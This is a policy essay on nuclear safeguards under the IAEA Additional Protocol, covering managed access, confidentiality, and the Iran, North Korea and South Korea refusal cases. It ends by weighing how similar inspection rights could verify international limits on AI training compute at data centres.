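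Some of their advice would not suit every state. They say that maps for the Agency should be precise enough to limit access to the area where the declared activity takes place, with everything else marked "off limits". That may be a reasonable way to define the location for a single research laboratory outside any nuclear site. But under the model protocol, inspectors may ask to visit any place on a site, even one marked "off limits" on a map.

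*Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (2018), a survey of 20 states and EURATOM (the European nuclear authority) by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes a different approach already in use at an enrichment site. One state had agreed with the IAEA that inspectors would start each visit by discussing the order of their activities and their routes with the operator, who could then prepare each area before they reached it. The state considered this enough to protect sensitive technology, safety and commercial information. The survey gives the state's view and not the inspectors', but the arrangement at least keeps the purpose of the visit in the discussion. It also gives the operator some control over which room inspectors see last, which might allow time to remove evidence from it.

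Other operators in the survey had worried about security because the Agency could now go to more places. States and the Agency addressed these concerns by explaining the purpose of the visits and negotiating managed access. At a place that had long been free of nuclear material and now housed an unrelated business, the managers worried mainly about the interruption to their work.

Governments have also practised managed access at far more sensitive places. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (2017) lists joint exercises with the United Kingdom that include a familiarisation visit to AWE Burghfield, the British warhead assembly plant, and an exercise at Pantex, its American counterpart. Britain and Norway held a practice monitoring visit in Norway in June 2009, and the UK-Norway Initiative (2012) reports on a further exercise in 2010. These exercises concerned disarmament, in which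 inspectors would need to confirm that an object was a warhead without learning how it worked. That is harder than most complementary access, where the building's real purpose is usually not secret. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* defines managed access as the planning, methods and processes by which a host enables inspectors to reach specific locations, so a host must do more than list what inspectors may not see.

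### How the Chemical Weapons Convention strikes the balance

The techniques in the chemical treaty are for "challenge inspections", in which one member state accuses another of breaking the treaty and names a site for the treaty's inspectors to visit. The request includes a "requested perimeter", a line around the area that the accuser wants inspected. If the host objects, it can propose another line, and the two sides negotiate. The timetable for an undeclared site is as follows.

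| Hours after inspectors arrive at the point of entry | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The host has learned which site the inspectors will visit |
| 12 | The host has begun recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another, and talks at the point of entry have ended |
| 36 | The host has taken the inspectors to the perimeter, where they can start watching the exits |
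| 108 | The host has given access inside the requested perimeter |

The last deadline allows up to 72 hours of further talks at the site. If these fail, the host's alternative perimeter becomes final. That perimeter must contain the whole of the requested area, so the host can make inspectors start further away but cannot exclude a building within that area.

Under the chemical treaty, a host that uses all the time available can have 120 hours between learning the location and letting inspectors in, compared with a minimum of 24 hours' notice for most complementary access. Inspectors can partly make up for this delay by guarding the site while they wait, which Article 4 of the Additional Protocol does not provide for. They can photograph and film traffic at the exits, inspect departing vehicles under managed access and take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside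 the perimeter. But they may not search people or private cars leaving the site, so someone could still drive away with a computer drive or a flask.

The two treaties also differ on what a host may hold back. The chemical treaty lets a host take measures to protect national security, which the model protocol does not list as a ground for managed access. The host must allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitution's rules on property and searches. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way. Article 7 of the model protocol sets a firmer minimum, because managed access may not prevent the Agency from doing what is necessary, however hard the state has tried to find a substitute.

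These rules make sense for a host whose accuser may be a rival. The accuser can name a military base that has nothing to do with chemicals, and its observers may travel with the inspection team. The IAEA's secretariat chooses the places for complementary access itself, often without any suspicion, so it has less need for a long negotiation.

By 2021 no state had requested a challenge inspection, so the evidence on how they would work comes from practice inspections. The United Kingdom ran some at government-owned facilities, including sensitive sites, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the UK Parliament, they tested whether the government could demonstrate compliance and still protect its national security. The government presented its analysis to the negotiators in Geneva in July 1990 as *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*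 (1990).

### A workshop with a secret process

The rotor workshop on the industrial estate is a useful test of managed access because inspectors must ask detailed questions there and the owner has good reason to guard the answers. Such visits seem uncommon. VCDNP found only a few requests for access to declared manufacturing locations, and 86 per cent of complementary access in the EU states without nuclear weapons was to sites.

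In an example with invented figures, a workshop has declared 300 tubes in the past year, but the Agency knows that the workshop bought 12,000 kg of special steel. According to the owner, each tube starts as a 3 kg blank, so the workshop bought enough steel for 4,000 tubes. The owner says that the firm bought in bulk at a good price and that most of the steel is still in the store.

| What inspectors must establish | What the owner wants to hide | Arrangement |
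|---|---|---|
| How many tubes the firm made and where it sent them | Prices and contract terms | Inspectors read the production and shipping records with the prices covered |
| How much steel is left | The supplier's labels, which give the exact alloy | Staff cover the labels, and inspectors count every bundle |
| How much steel goes into a tube | The shape and wall thickness of the finished tube | Staff weigh blanks that inspectors have picked, and finished tubes stay under a cloth |
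| Whether the firm also assembles or tests centrifuges | Machine settings and special tools | Inspectors walk through every room, with screens off and tools covered |
| Whether anyone has handled uranium there | The polished surfaces of the tubes, which a wipe could damage | Inspectors swipe floors, benches and air ducts instead |

The firm can volunteer to weigh steel while inspectors watch, although Article 6 does not list this activity. Doing so would be in the firm's interest, because inspectors might otherwise ask to measure a finished tube.

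If the owner is telling the truth, the store should contain

12,000 − (300 × 3) = 11,100 kg

Suppose inspectors count 37 bundles, staff weigh several that the inspectors choose, and the total comes to about 11,040 kg. The missing 60 kg would make 20 tubes, and a bin of spoilt blanks could easily explain it. The Agency could reasonably conclude that the firm did not turn this steel into thousands of undeclared tubes, though it could not rule out another batch of steel it did not know about.

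Now suppose the owner covers the whole store with a sheet instead of covering only the labels. The inspectors still see the records, the blanks and every room, and their swipes are still clean. But they can no longer tell whether the heap under the sheet is 11,100 kg of steel or empty crates. If the firm had made 3,700 undeclared tubes and sent them to a secret enrichment plant, the visit could look the same. The inspectors therefore have no basis for answering the question that brought them there.

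The owner had a legitimate reason to hide the alloy in both versions, but the sheet covered much more than the alloy. If the store itself contained another secret, staff could carry all the bundles into the yard and lay them out together. Bringing them out one at a time would be less convincing, because staff could show inspectors the same bundle twice.

### Who decides what "credible assurance" requires

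An owner might insist that the records and clean swipe samples gave enough assurance, even with the steel under a sheet. If the inspectors disagreed, Article 7 doesn't specify who would decide. Earlier drafts referred to activities necessary to "determine" the absence of undeclared material and activities. Germany objected that determining absence was impossible in practice. The secretariat thought it could be done for a specific location, though not for a whole state. The final wording is "credible assurance", and the word "credible" came from the United States.

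Greece proposed adding that the necessary activities were those the Agency "deems necessary". The chairman thought this superfluous because it was already generally understood that the Agency would decide. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the record is explicit on this point. Another, practical argument for letting the Agency decide is that it has to stand behind the assurance. If the state could decide when inspectors had seen enough, the condition in Article 7 would not restrain the state.

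A state could reply that the committee considered the extra words and left them out, and that a treaty's text normally counts for more than a chairman's remark about it. Article 7 also requires the Agency and the state to make the arrangements together. If inspectors could call any activity necessary, they could gain access to any commercial secret.

The word "necessary" leaves some room for compromise between the two positions. A more revealing method isn't necessary if a less revealing one would give the same assurance. Inspectors at the workshop could therefore insist on seeing the steel, because none of the alternatives on offer would be enough, but not on measuring a finished tube when weighing a blank would answer their question.

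On balance the Agency has the stronger claim to decide, but its inspectors cannot physically enforce the decision. If the escort refuses to lift the sheet, the inspectors cannot lift it themselves. They can say that the arrangement is unsatisfactory and that the question remains open.

### Keeping secrets after the visit

Inspectors inevitably learn some things that a state or firm wants to keep private. Article 15 requires the Agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The regime must include principles for handling such information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board of Governors approves the regime and reviews it periodically.

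Under the basic agreement, a state can ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises, so that it need not leave the country. The IAEA says that such documents normally stay at the facility under IAEA seal. Article 14 of the protocol also requires the IAEA to take account of commercial secrets and sensitive designs when it transmits data from its cameras and instruments.

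Japan complained during the negotiations that an early draft promised a stringent regime but provided no mechanism for one. It pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a separate annex on confidentiality. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, that annex is an integral and equally binding part of the treaty. The convention also bars inspectors on a challenge inspection from keeping material that turns out to be irrelevant, but Article 15 has no such rule. The IAEA's secretariat preferred to leave the practical measures out of the protocol so that it could keep improving them. This is sensible for matters such as computer security, but it means states have to rely on rules that the Agency and its Board can change without a new treaty.

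Article 15 is also vague about what happens after a leak. Spain wanted it to spell out the Agency's responsibility, and Germany wanted every member state to treat a breach by an Agency employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. South Korea proposed an independent commission to monitor the regime. None of these proposals was included in the article. Brazil pointed out that it would be hard to prosecute inspectors who disclosed secrets after leaving the Agency. The secretariat said that it was considering stronger penalties in its staff rules, and that the basic agreement already provided for settling a state's claim against the Agency under international law. That remedy might be slow and uncertain for a firm whose process had leaked to a competitor, particularly since the firm's government would have to bring the claim.

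Inspectors will remember what they have seen, however strict the confidentiality rules are. This matters most for proliferation-sensitive information, which the state may not want inspectors to learn at all. A cover on a centrifuge protects its design better than a promise of confidentiality does. The promise may be enough for prices or customer lists, and a firm that trusts it can show inspectors more and spend less time covering items.

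The Board generally endorsed the secretariat's plan for the regime in March 1997, and the secretariat sent the Board more papers on it until at least 2002. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no case in which the Agency had broken its duty of confidentiality under the basic agreement. That is somewhat reassuring, although a firm might never discover that a competitor had learned its method from an inspector.

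## Reports, disputes and refusals after a request for access

### What the state hears after a visit

Article 10 of the Additional Protocol requires the Agency to tell the state, within 60 days of a visit, which activities the inspectors carried out. If they came because of a question or inconsistency, the Agency must also report the results as soon as possible, and at most 30 days after establishing them. Once a year it must give the state the conclusions it has drawn from all its work under the protocol.

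Suppose inspectors take swipes at the port warehouse on 1 March. The Agency must tell the state what they did by 30 April. If it establishes the results on 10 June, it must report them by 10 July. The article does not limit how long the Agency can take to transport and analyse the samples and establish the results.

The state may learn less after a visit for general assurance than after one to resolve a question. If inspectors take swipes in the cafeteria at Ruritania's research centre for general assurance, the Agency has to tell Ruritania that they took them, but not what the laboratory found. It would presumably raise an odd result with Ruritania as a new question. If the swipes were clean, Ruritania might hear nothing more until the annual conclusions.

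### How a visit feeds the broader conclusion

The Agency's analysts in Vienna combine the inspectors' findings with the state's declarations, its nuclear accounts, satellite images and other information, and assess the country as a whole rather than passing or failing each visit. They can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities only if they have found no sign of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities.

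If the Agency cannot draw the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities, it may still conclude that the declared material did. It drew only this narrower conclusion for 61 of the states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 2025, EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states received the broader conclusion and 63 were still being evaluated.

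Finding only furniture in a furniture store adds only a little to the case for the broader conclusion, because the country has thousands of other buildings, but finding an unexplained hot cell there could delay the conclusion for the whole country. The conclusion also depends on how thoroughly the Agency has looked, since analysts who have seen no sign of a secret plant may have missed it.

States can wait a long time for the broader conclusion without being under suspicion. Morocco first received it for 2024, although its protocol had been in force since April 2011, according to the NPT Briefing Book. Ukraine did not receive it for 2025. The EEAS attributes this to conditions outside Ukraine's control that kept the Agency from verifying some declared material, and says the Agency found nothing that raised a proliferation concern.

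### When a state cannot let inspectors in

The protocol allows a state to limit a visit by sending escorts, keeping inspectors to working hours and asking for managed access to protect a secret. But a state breaches the protocol if it keeps inspectors out of a building on a nuclear site after proper notice, because Article 5.a makes no exception for states that find access difficult.

The rules are less strict for places outside sites. A state that is "unable" to provide access to a declared workshop or research laboratory under Article 5.b must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the Agency's requirements without delay by other means. For a place that the Agency names under Article 5.c, the state can also offer access to adjacent locations.

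The protocol does not define "unable". A state would be unable to provide access if a landslide blocked the only road. It probably would be too if a court refused to allow entry to a private warehouse, since governments raised constitutional limits on searches during the negotiations. A state that refused access because a minister wanted to avoid embarrassment would be unwilling rather than unable.

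The case is harder when a government has accepted the protocol but never passed a law letting officials enter private property. Under general treaty law, a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach. The government's lawyers could answer that Article 5.b provides an alternative for this difficulty. The Agency would have good grounds to object if the government had had years to pass the law.

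Any alternative the state offers has to help answer the question that prompted the request. Suppose a court blocks entry to the port warehouse, and the state offers swipe samples from the loading yard and the lorries that carried the crates. If the Agency suspects that someone repacked uranium powder in the warehouse, those samples might answer the question. If it suspects that the warehouse holds centrifuge parts that have never touched uranium, the state would do better to persuade the owner to bring the crates outside and open them in front of the inspectors.

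The protocol requires a state to make every reasonable effort, so a state that does this has not broken the protocol, even if the Agency remains unsatisfied. But the Agency need not treat the question as closed. It could withhold the broader conclusion or seek a special inspection.

The rule is stricter for sites for practical reasons. The state already licenses the operators there, so it can make access a condition of the licence. Substitutes for access are also less useful at sites, because inspectors who want general assurance that a building contains nothing undeclared usually have to look inside it.

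### Entering private property in the United States

The United States is an example of how a government can turn the protocol into a power to enter a private firm. Congress passed the US Additional Protocol Implementation Act in December 2006, and in February 2008 the president issued an order to carry it out, according to the text on GovInfo, the federal publishing service. The protocol entered into force in January 2009, more than ten years after the United States signed it.

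Under the U.S. Code's *Requirement for authority to conduct complementary access*, IAEA inspectors need the US government's authorization for any complementary access in the United States. The firm being inspected receives a separate notice for each visit, and both the inspectors and the US officials with them must show their credentials before they enter.

If the firm does not consent, the government may ask a judge for an administrative search warrant. American health and safety inspectors use the same type of warrant, which does not require the government to show that the owner has probably committed a crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Consents, warrants, and complementary access*, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant once the government has submitted an affidavit stating, among other things, that the protocol is in force and that the location is subject to complementary access. The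 judge hears only the government's side unless the government asks for a different procedure. Refusing consent will therefore often delay the visit by some hours but is unlikely to stop it.

When access is requested with two hours' notice or less, the version of the law on GovInfo lets the government enter without consent or a warrant, to the extent the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows. That amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and Congress cannot override it by ordinary law. The government would probably have a stronger legal case for entering a reactor this way, because its operator expects close regulation, than for entering a tenant's office next door.

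The United States also excludes activities of direct national security significance from access, along with the locations and information associated with them. Under the federal regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, an American official called the Host Team Leader determines whether each request to see an area, building or item is consistent with the protocol. The United States thus makes the first decision about what inspectors may see, and the inspectors have no way to check whether a place closed to them involves national security.

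A state bound by the full model text has no such exclusion. If Japan adopted the same regulation, its duties under its protocol would not change, and inspectors could still ask to enter any building on a Japanese nuclear site. Japan could cover sensitive equipment only if the inspectors could still reach a credible finding.

This difference follows from the NPT, which recognizes the United States as a nuclear-weapon state. A hidden weapons workshop in Japan would break Japan's promise not to have nuclear weapons, but the United States has made no such promise. Complementary access in the United States therefore cannot provide the same assurance about undeclared nuclear work as it can in Japan, though it can show other countries' firms that American firms share some of the burden.

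### What happens after a refusal

If a state refuses access, the inspectors cannot force their way in. They can only report what happened, and the Agency then tries to persuade the state. The protocol has no dispute procedure of its own, so the Agency and the state use the one in the basic safeguards agreement. The state can bring a disagreement to the Board of Governors, and either side can take it to arbitration.

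Arbitration could give a dishonest state months to clear out a building. If the Board decides that an action by a state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nobody has diverted safeguarded material, it can therefore call on the state to act without delay, even if arbitration is under way.

If the state still refuses, the Board may find that the state is in non-compliance with its obligations, or that the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. The second finding does not require proof of diversion. Under the Agency's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy any non-compliance it finds, and must report it to all member states, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

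The dispute over Iran's refusal of complementary access in 2020 took more than six years to reach the Security Council. Iran had signed a protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force, and was applying it provisionally, as Article 17 allows. The Agency sent three letters with questions about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities, followed by three reminders, the last on 17 January 2020. After receiving no clarification, it gave notice on 26 and 27 January, citing Article 5.c, that inspectors wanted to visit two locations on 28 and 30 January, according to the IAEA (2020).

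Iran did not let the inspectors in. In a June resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA Board stressed the importance of facilitating access when the Agency gives notice. Inspectors reached both places in August and September, about seven months after the dates in the notices. They found uranium particles despite the delay, as inspectors had at Kalaye in 2003.

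The dispute then turned from access to explanations. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. The finding was based on the safeguards agreement, which remained in force, rather than the protocol, which Iran had stopped applying in 2021.

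The Board then waited 15 months before reporting Iran to the Security Council. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2026) describes reporting Iran as a "mandatory action" that the Board had postponed to give Iran more time. The Statute sets no deadline for this step, and the Board evidently thinks it has some choice over timing.

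By the time the Board acted, the old particles were less urgent than Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the nuclear plants that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025. Before the attacks, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). It has been unable to verify that stock since. The plants and the uranium were both declared, so inspectors did not need complementary access to check them.

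On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran. Iran's ambassador said the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The four governments that sponsored the resolution replied that, according to the Agency, no technical or safety reason currently prevented inspectors from entering. Iran's argument could excuse a delay at a collapsed tunnel, but it does not explain why Iran gave the Agency no information about its material.

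The report to the Security Council does not itself impose a penalty. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the report in the Board, and either can veto sanctions in the Council. Iran's case came before the Council on 27 October 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the Director General asked Iran for access again at the meeting, and that many saw the referral as largely symbolic.

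### Special inspections

When other access fails, the Agency can seek a special inspection under the basic safeguards agreement if its information is still inadequate after the state's explanations and routine inspections. It can do this even in states that have never accepted an additional protocol.

A special inspection can go further than complementary access in some respects. The Agency can ask for information as well as access to a place, so it could request the laboratory notebooks that Article 6 of the protocol does not cover. A state also cannot meet its obligation just by making every reasonable effort. However, the extra access requires the state's agreement, unless the Board decides that it is essential and urgent.

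Romania's new government requested a special inspection in April 1992 after discovering that scientists under the former regime had carried out undeclared experiments in reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors confirmed that the scientists had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985, according to the UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992). The Board was satisfied that Romania had corrected the problem and thanked the government for coming forward, but still reported the case to the Security Council, only for information.

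North Korea's case shows how the same power works against an unwilling state. Its safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992, and it declared a small amount of plutonium that it said came from a single reprocessing campaign in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the associated waste, which did not match each other or the history North Korea gave for the fuel. The Agency could not rule out that the country had separated more plutonium, perhaps grams or perhaps kilograms.

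Waste from any further campaigns might have settled the question, and the Agency believed two sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre were connected with such waste. Officials had briefly visited one in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. The Agency later received information that the building also had an underground level. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes what happened next.

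| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 November–1 December 1992 | Agency officials ask North Korea's atomic energy minister for access to the underground level |
| 20–22 January 1993 | A senior Agency team visits North Korea and asks to see both sites; North Korea refuses |
| 9 February | The Director General formally requests a special inspection, with access to records and both sites |
| 25 February | The Board decides that the access is essential and urgent |
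| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will withdraw from the NPT |
| 1 April | The Board finds non-compliance, finds that the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, and reports both findings to the Security Council |

The IAEA had first tried to arrange an informal visit by officials because it thought North Korea would accept this more easily than a special inspection, which the IAEA had never before used at an undeclared site. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council only 51 days after the formal request.

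North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the Agency had relied on information from a third party. The Director General replied that a site could not be exempt because it was military, and offered to discuss ways to protect secrets if inspectors could still take samples. The Agency had a strong answer to the second objection, because its own samples had cast doubt on North Korea's declaration before anyone discussed an underground floor. Inspectors used the third-party information to decide where to look, but they also had other grounds for looking.

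The special inspection never took place. In June 1993, one day before North Korea's withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States persuaded it to suspend the withdrawal and accept normal inspections at its seven declared sites, according to a history of the Agency on a UN website. North Korea continued to obstruct inspectors. On 31 March 1994 the Security Council called on it to cooperate, according to the IAEA, but in May it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its main reactor in a way that kept the Agency from checking how long the fuel had been inside. That evidence was lost even though the Board had used every step available to it.

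### What the protocol changed in South Korea

The Agency sought access to the same South Korean laboratory both before and after the country's protocol entered into force. On 10 December 2002, and again on 1 April 2003, it asked to visit a laser research centre in Daejeon that belonged to the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). Lasers can enrich uranium, and the Agency wanted to confirm what researchers were doing there. South Korea had no protocol in force at the time, so the Agency could only ask for the visit as a voluntary "transparency measure", and South Korea refused both times.

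The protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004, and inspectors visited the centre in March but still could not take environmental samples. South Korea said sampling had to wait until it had submitted its first declaration, and continued to say that its laser enrichment research involved no nuclear material.

The objection to sampling had some basis in the text. Article 3 gives a state 180 days to submit most of its first declaration. Until then, the Agency has no declaration whose correctness it can question and may have no official site boundary. But the institute already had safeguarded facilities, and Article 6 allows sampling anywhere on a site. The Agency could have argued that it kept this right even without a site map. Waiting for the declaration could also give a state with something to hide six months to clean up.

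On 23 August 2004 South Korea submitted its declaration and told the Agency that KAERI scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The government said it had discovered the experiments only in June. An inspection team arrived within a week. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes further admissions that South Korea made in response to the Agency's inquiries over the next two months.

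| Undeclared work | Date | Material | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–81 | 700 g of uranium dioxide powder, barely enriched | The Agency asked about it after reading open sources |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in 2.5 kg of irradiated depleted uranium | The Agency found particles in samples |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg of natural uranium metal | South Korea disclosed it during the Agency's visits in 2004 |
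| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 3.5 kg of uranium metal used; 200 mg enriched to 10.2 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent | South Korea included it in its first declaration |

South Korea disclosed its laser experiments mostly because of the protocol. The government had to describe its research in a formal declaration that inspectors could check, and it found or admitted the experiments while preparing that declaration. The visit in March had not revealed them. By August the laser equipment had been dismantled, but inspectors could examine the parts, seal the main components and interview the scientists. The average enrichment of the product matched South Korea's account.

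The protocol played a much smaller part in the plutonium case. In November 1997, more than six years before the protocol took effect, the Agency detected two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from hot cells beside a research reactor in Seoul. The Agency treated the result with caution because sampling in hot cells was still new to it. It raised the matter with South Korea in December 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. A second set of samples confirmed the result in October 2003. South Korea admitted the experiment on 31 March 2004.

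Some questions arose too late for the Agency to answer firmly. South Korea had dismantled its uranium metal laboratories in 1994, so the Agency could not confirm how much metal they had made. The records agreed with South Korea's declaration, but South Korea had also supplied the records.

The Director General called South Korea's failures to report "a matter of serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. The Board agreed in November 2004 and closed the discussion with a statement by its chair (IAEA, 2004). The Board made no formal finding of non-compliance and did not report the country to the Security Council.

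The Board's decision not to report South Korea is hard to reconcile with its treatment of Romania. Romania had separated less plutonium than South Korea had produced, and had volunteered the information, yet the Board reported Romania. South Korea had refused two requests for a visit and given the Agency false assurances about its laser research. The Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance that it "finds", so the Board can avoid reporting a country by not making a finding. It may have thought that South Korea's later cooperation made a report unnecessary. But another government facing a formal finding can cite South Korea and ask why the Board is treating the two countries differently.

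### Should the Agency use its contested powers more readily?

The Agency could press harder by naming more locations under Article 5.c and by asking for special inspections when a state refuses. The main argument for doing so is that waiting gives a state time to dismantle equipment. South Korea kept inspectors out of the laser centre for 15 months after the first request, and the Agency did not escalate. In Iran, the Agency went through three letters and three reminders before it asked for access.

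The Agency hardly ever uses special inspections, and if they happen only in a crisis, any request for one sounds like an accusation. This gives the Agency another reason to avoid them. More frequent requests, including some to states with good reputations, might make refusals look more unusual and acceptance less humiliating. Romania's special inspection passed without a crisis, but Romania had asked for it.

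North Korea's response is the main argument for caution. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT 31 days after the Director General's formal request, and the Agency came close to losing the inspections it already had. A state that leaves the treaty can end up with no safeguards at all, which is worse than leaving one building unvisited. But if threatening to leave wins concessions, states have a strong reason to do it. The Agency would also have had trouble defending its work in North Korea if it had ignored samples that contradicted the country's declaration.

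Another objection is that the Agency's information may be unreliable. In a note published by the IAEA, Iran complained that the requests for access to two locations lacked the credible reasons that Article 4.c requires, and that the Agency had offered only copies of papers. If such papers come from a rival's intelligence service, they may be wrong or forged, and governments with large intelligence services could end up choosing where inspectors go. These risks are a good reason to check the papers against satellite images, trade records and the Agency's own samples, but a weaker reason to refuse sampling, which could help disprove a false allegation.

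Iran also complained of unequal treatment. By its count, it hosted 33 of the 45 complementary accesses carried out in 2018 in states that had protocols but not the broader conclusion. The comparison is somewhat misleading, because few other states in that group had a nuclear programme of similar size. Iran's 33 accesses were about 18 per cent of the 183 carried out worldwide that year.

A formal finding may also have effects that the Agency cannot control. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, writes that the June 2025 finding against Iran seemed to begin an escalation that culminated in the air strikes. Iran then accused the Director General of bias. The order of events does not prove that the finding caused the strikes. But inspectors lost access to the damaged plants afterwards, so anyone who favours more findings has to consider how other governments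 might use them.

The Agency should probably ask for access earlier but remain selective about special inspections. Under the protocol, it can visit any building on a site without alleging anything, and it can ask for samples elsewhere once it has a genuine question. If it does both regularly in many countries, a request will seem less like an accusation. Its case for a special inspection is strongest when its own measurements contradict a declaration and other information points to a particular place, as in North Korea. Even then, the state may refuse a request that the Board backs, so the Agency needs to ask while it can still collect other evidence.

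## Which of these rights would work for AI inspections

No international regulatory body for AI exists yet, so nobody has tried anything like complementary access at a data centre, but researchers have drafted several inspection schemes. Most focus on "training", the computation that creates an AI model, because large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a file of "weights", the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inspectors would therefore have to deal with both heavy equipment, which is hard to hide, and data, which anyone with access can copy or delete.

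### What the proposals would allow

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty. MIRI is a US group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre.

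Under the same draft, each state declares every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. It lists the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where available, and updates the list every 90 days. Declared clusters are checked continuously on site, so notice periods hardly matter there. For suspected sites elsewhere, the draft allows challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host must give access within 24 hours. Until access is given, officials from another member state may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. A country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

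*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses a database of 33 arms control treaties and proposes a different design. A new organisation would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit if the monitoring showed an anomaly or a member state asked, and would routinely visit the largest facilities. The proposal leaves the detailed rules on access for later work.

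*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) emphasises technical checks of computation, backed by whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Inspectors would check that chips had not gone to undeclared data centres and that nobody had tampered with the chips' security features. If they found an ambiguous sign of a violation, they could first ask for clarification, then investigate, demand more intrusive checks or ask for a temporary shutdown. The IAEA handles questions and inconsistencies in a similar way, although a shutdown goes well beyond anything in the Additional Protocol.

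### Reasons for a visit

Baker and colleagues divide verification into three parts that fit the history of complementary access fairly well. Inspectors must check that declared computing follows the rules, that known data centres are not running undeclared work, and that no data centres are hidden. In Iraq, the corresponding problems were the declared uranium, the unvisited buildings at Tuwaitha, and the military camps that were not on any list.

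The protocol's reasons for access would therefore need little change. An AI inspectorate could visit declared data centres selectively, without suspecting anything, and could visit other sites to resolve a question. Suppose a firm declares 2,000 chips, but export records show that it bought 5,000. Like the rotor workshop's surplus steel, this inconsistency could have an innocent explanation, such as chips still in their boxes.

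Inspectors also benefit from the world's finite supply of AI chips. Each chip they can account for leaves less computing power for secret work, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The argument weakens if a state can make chips in secret, but chip factories are expensive and use scarce equipment. Scher and colleagues note that a single company, ASML, makes all the machines for one critical step in producing the most advanced chips.

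Deciding to inspect is a bigger difficulty. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection needs credible information and the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The IAEA's secretariat, by contrast, can name a location without asking the Board of Governors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically not requested challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful patron, and would let anomalies in computing data trigger an inspection automatically.

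An automatic trigger would remove the veto but might produce many false alarms, since a data centre's power use can jump because of a new customer or a hot week. An operator who learned the threshold could also stay just below it. A better rule would probably have an anomaly trigger a question automatically and let a secretariat decide whether to visit. The cap of 20 challenge inspections also looks low for a country with many data centres. Iran says it hosted 33 complementary accesses in 2018 alone.

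### Data centres as sites

A large data centre would make a good "site" in the protocol's sense. It has a boundary, an operator and a known purpose, and inspectors could ask to see its network rooms and electrical equipment as well as its chips. According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably locate those with around 10,000. They are unsure about those with around 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

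Their own limit is much lower. Three servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would have to be declared. A state could put three servers in the back room of almost any office, so inspectors would rarely know which office to name. But a cluster this small is slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

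Small clusters matter more if a developer can link them. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors with a right to enter one building would then see only a small part of the work.
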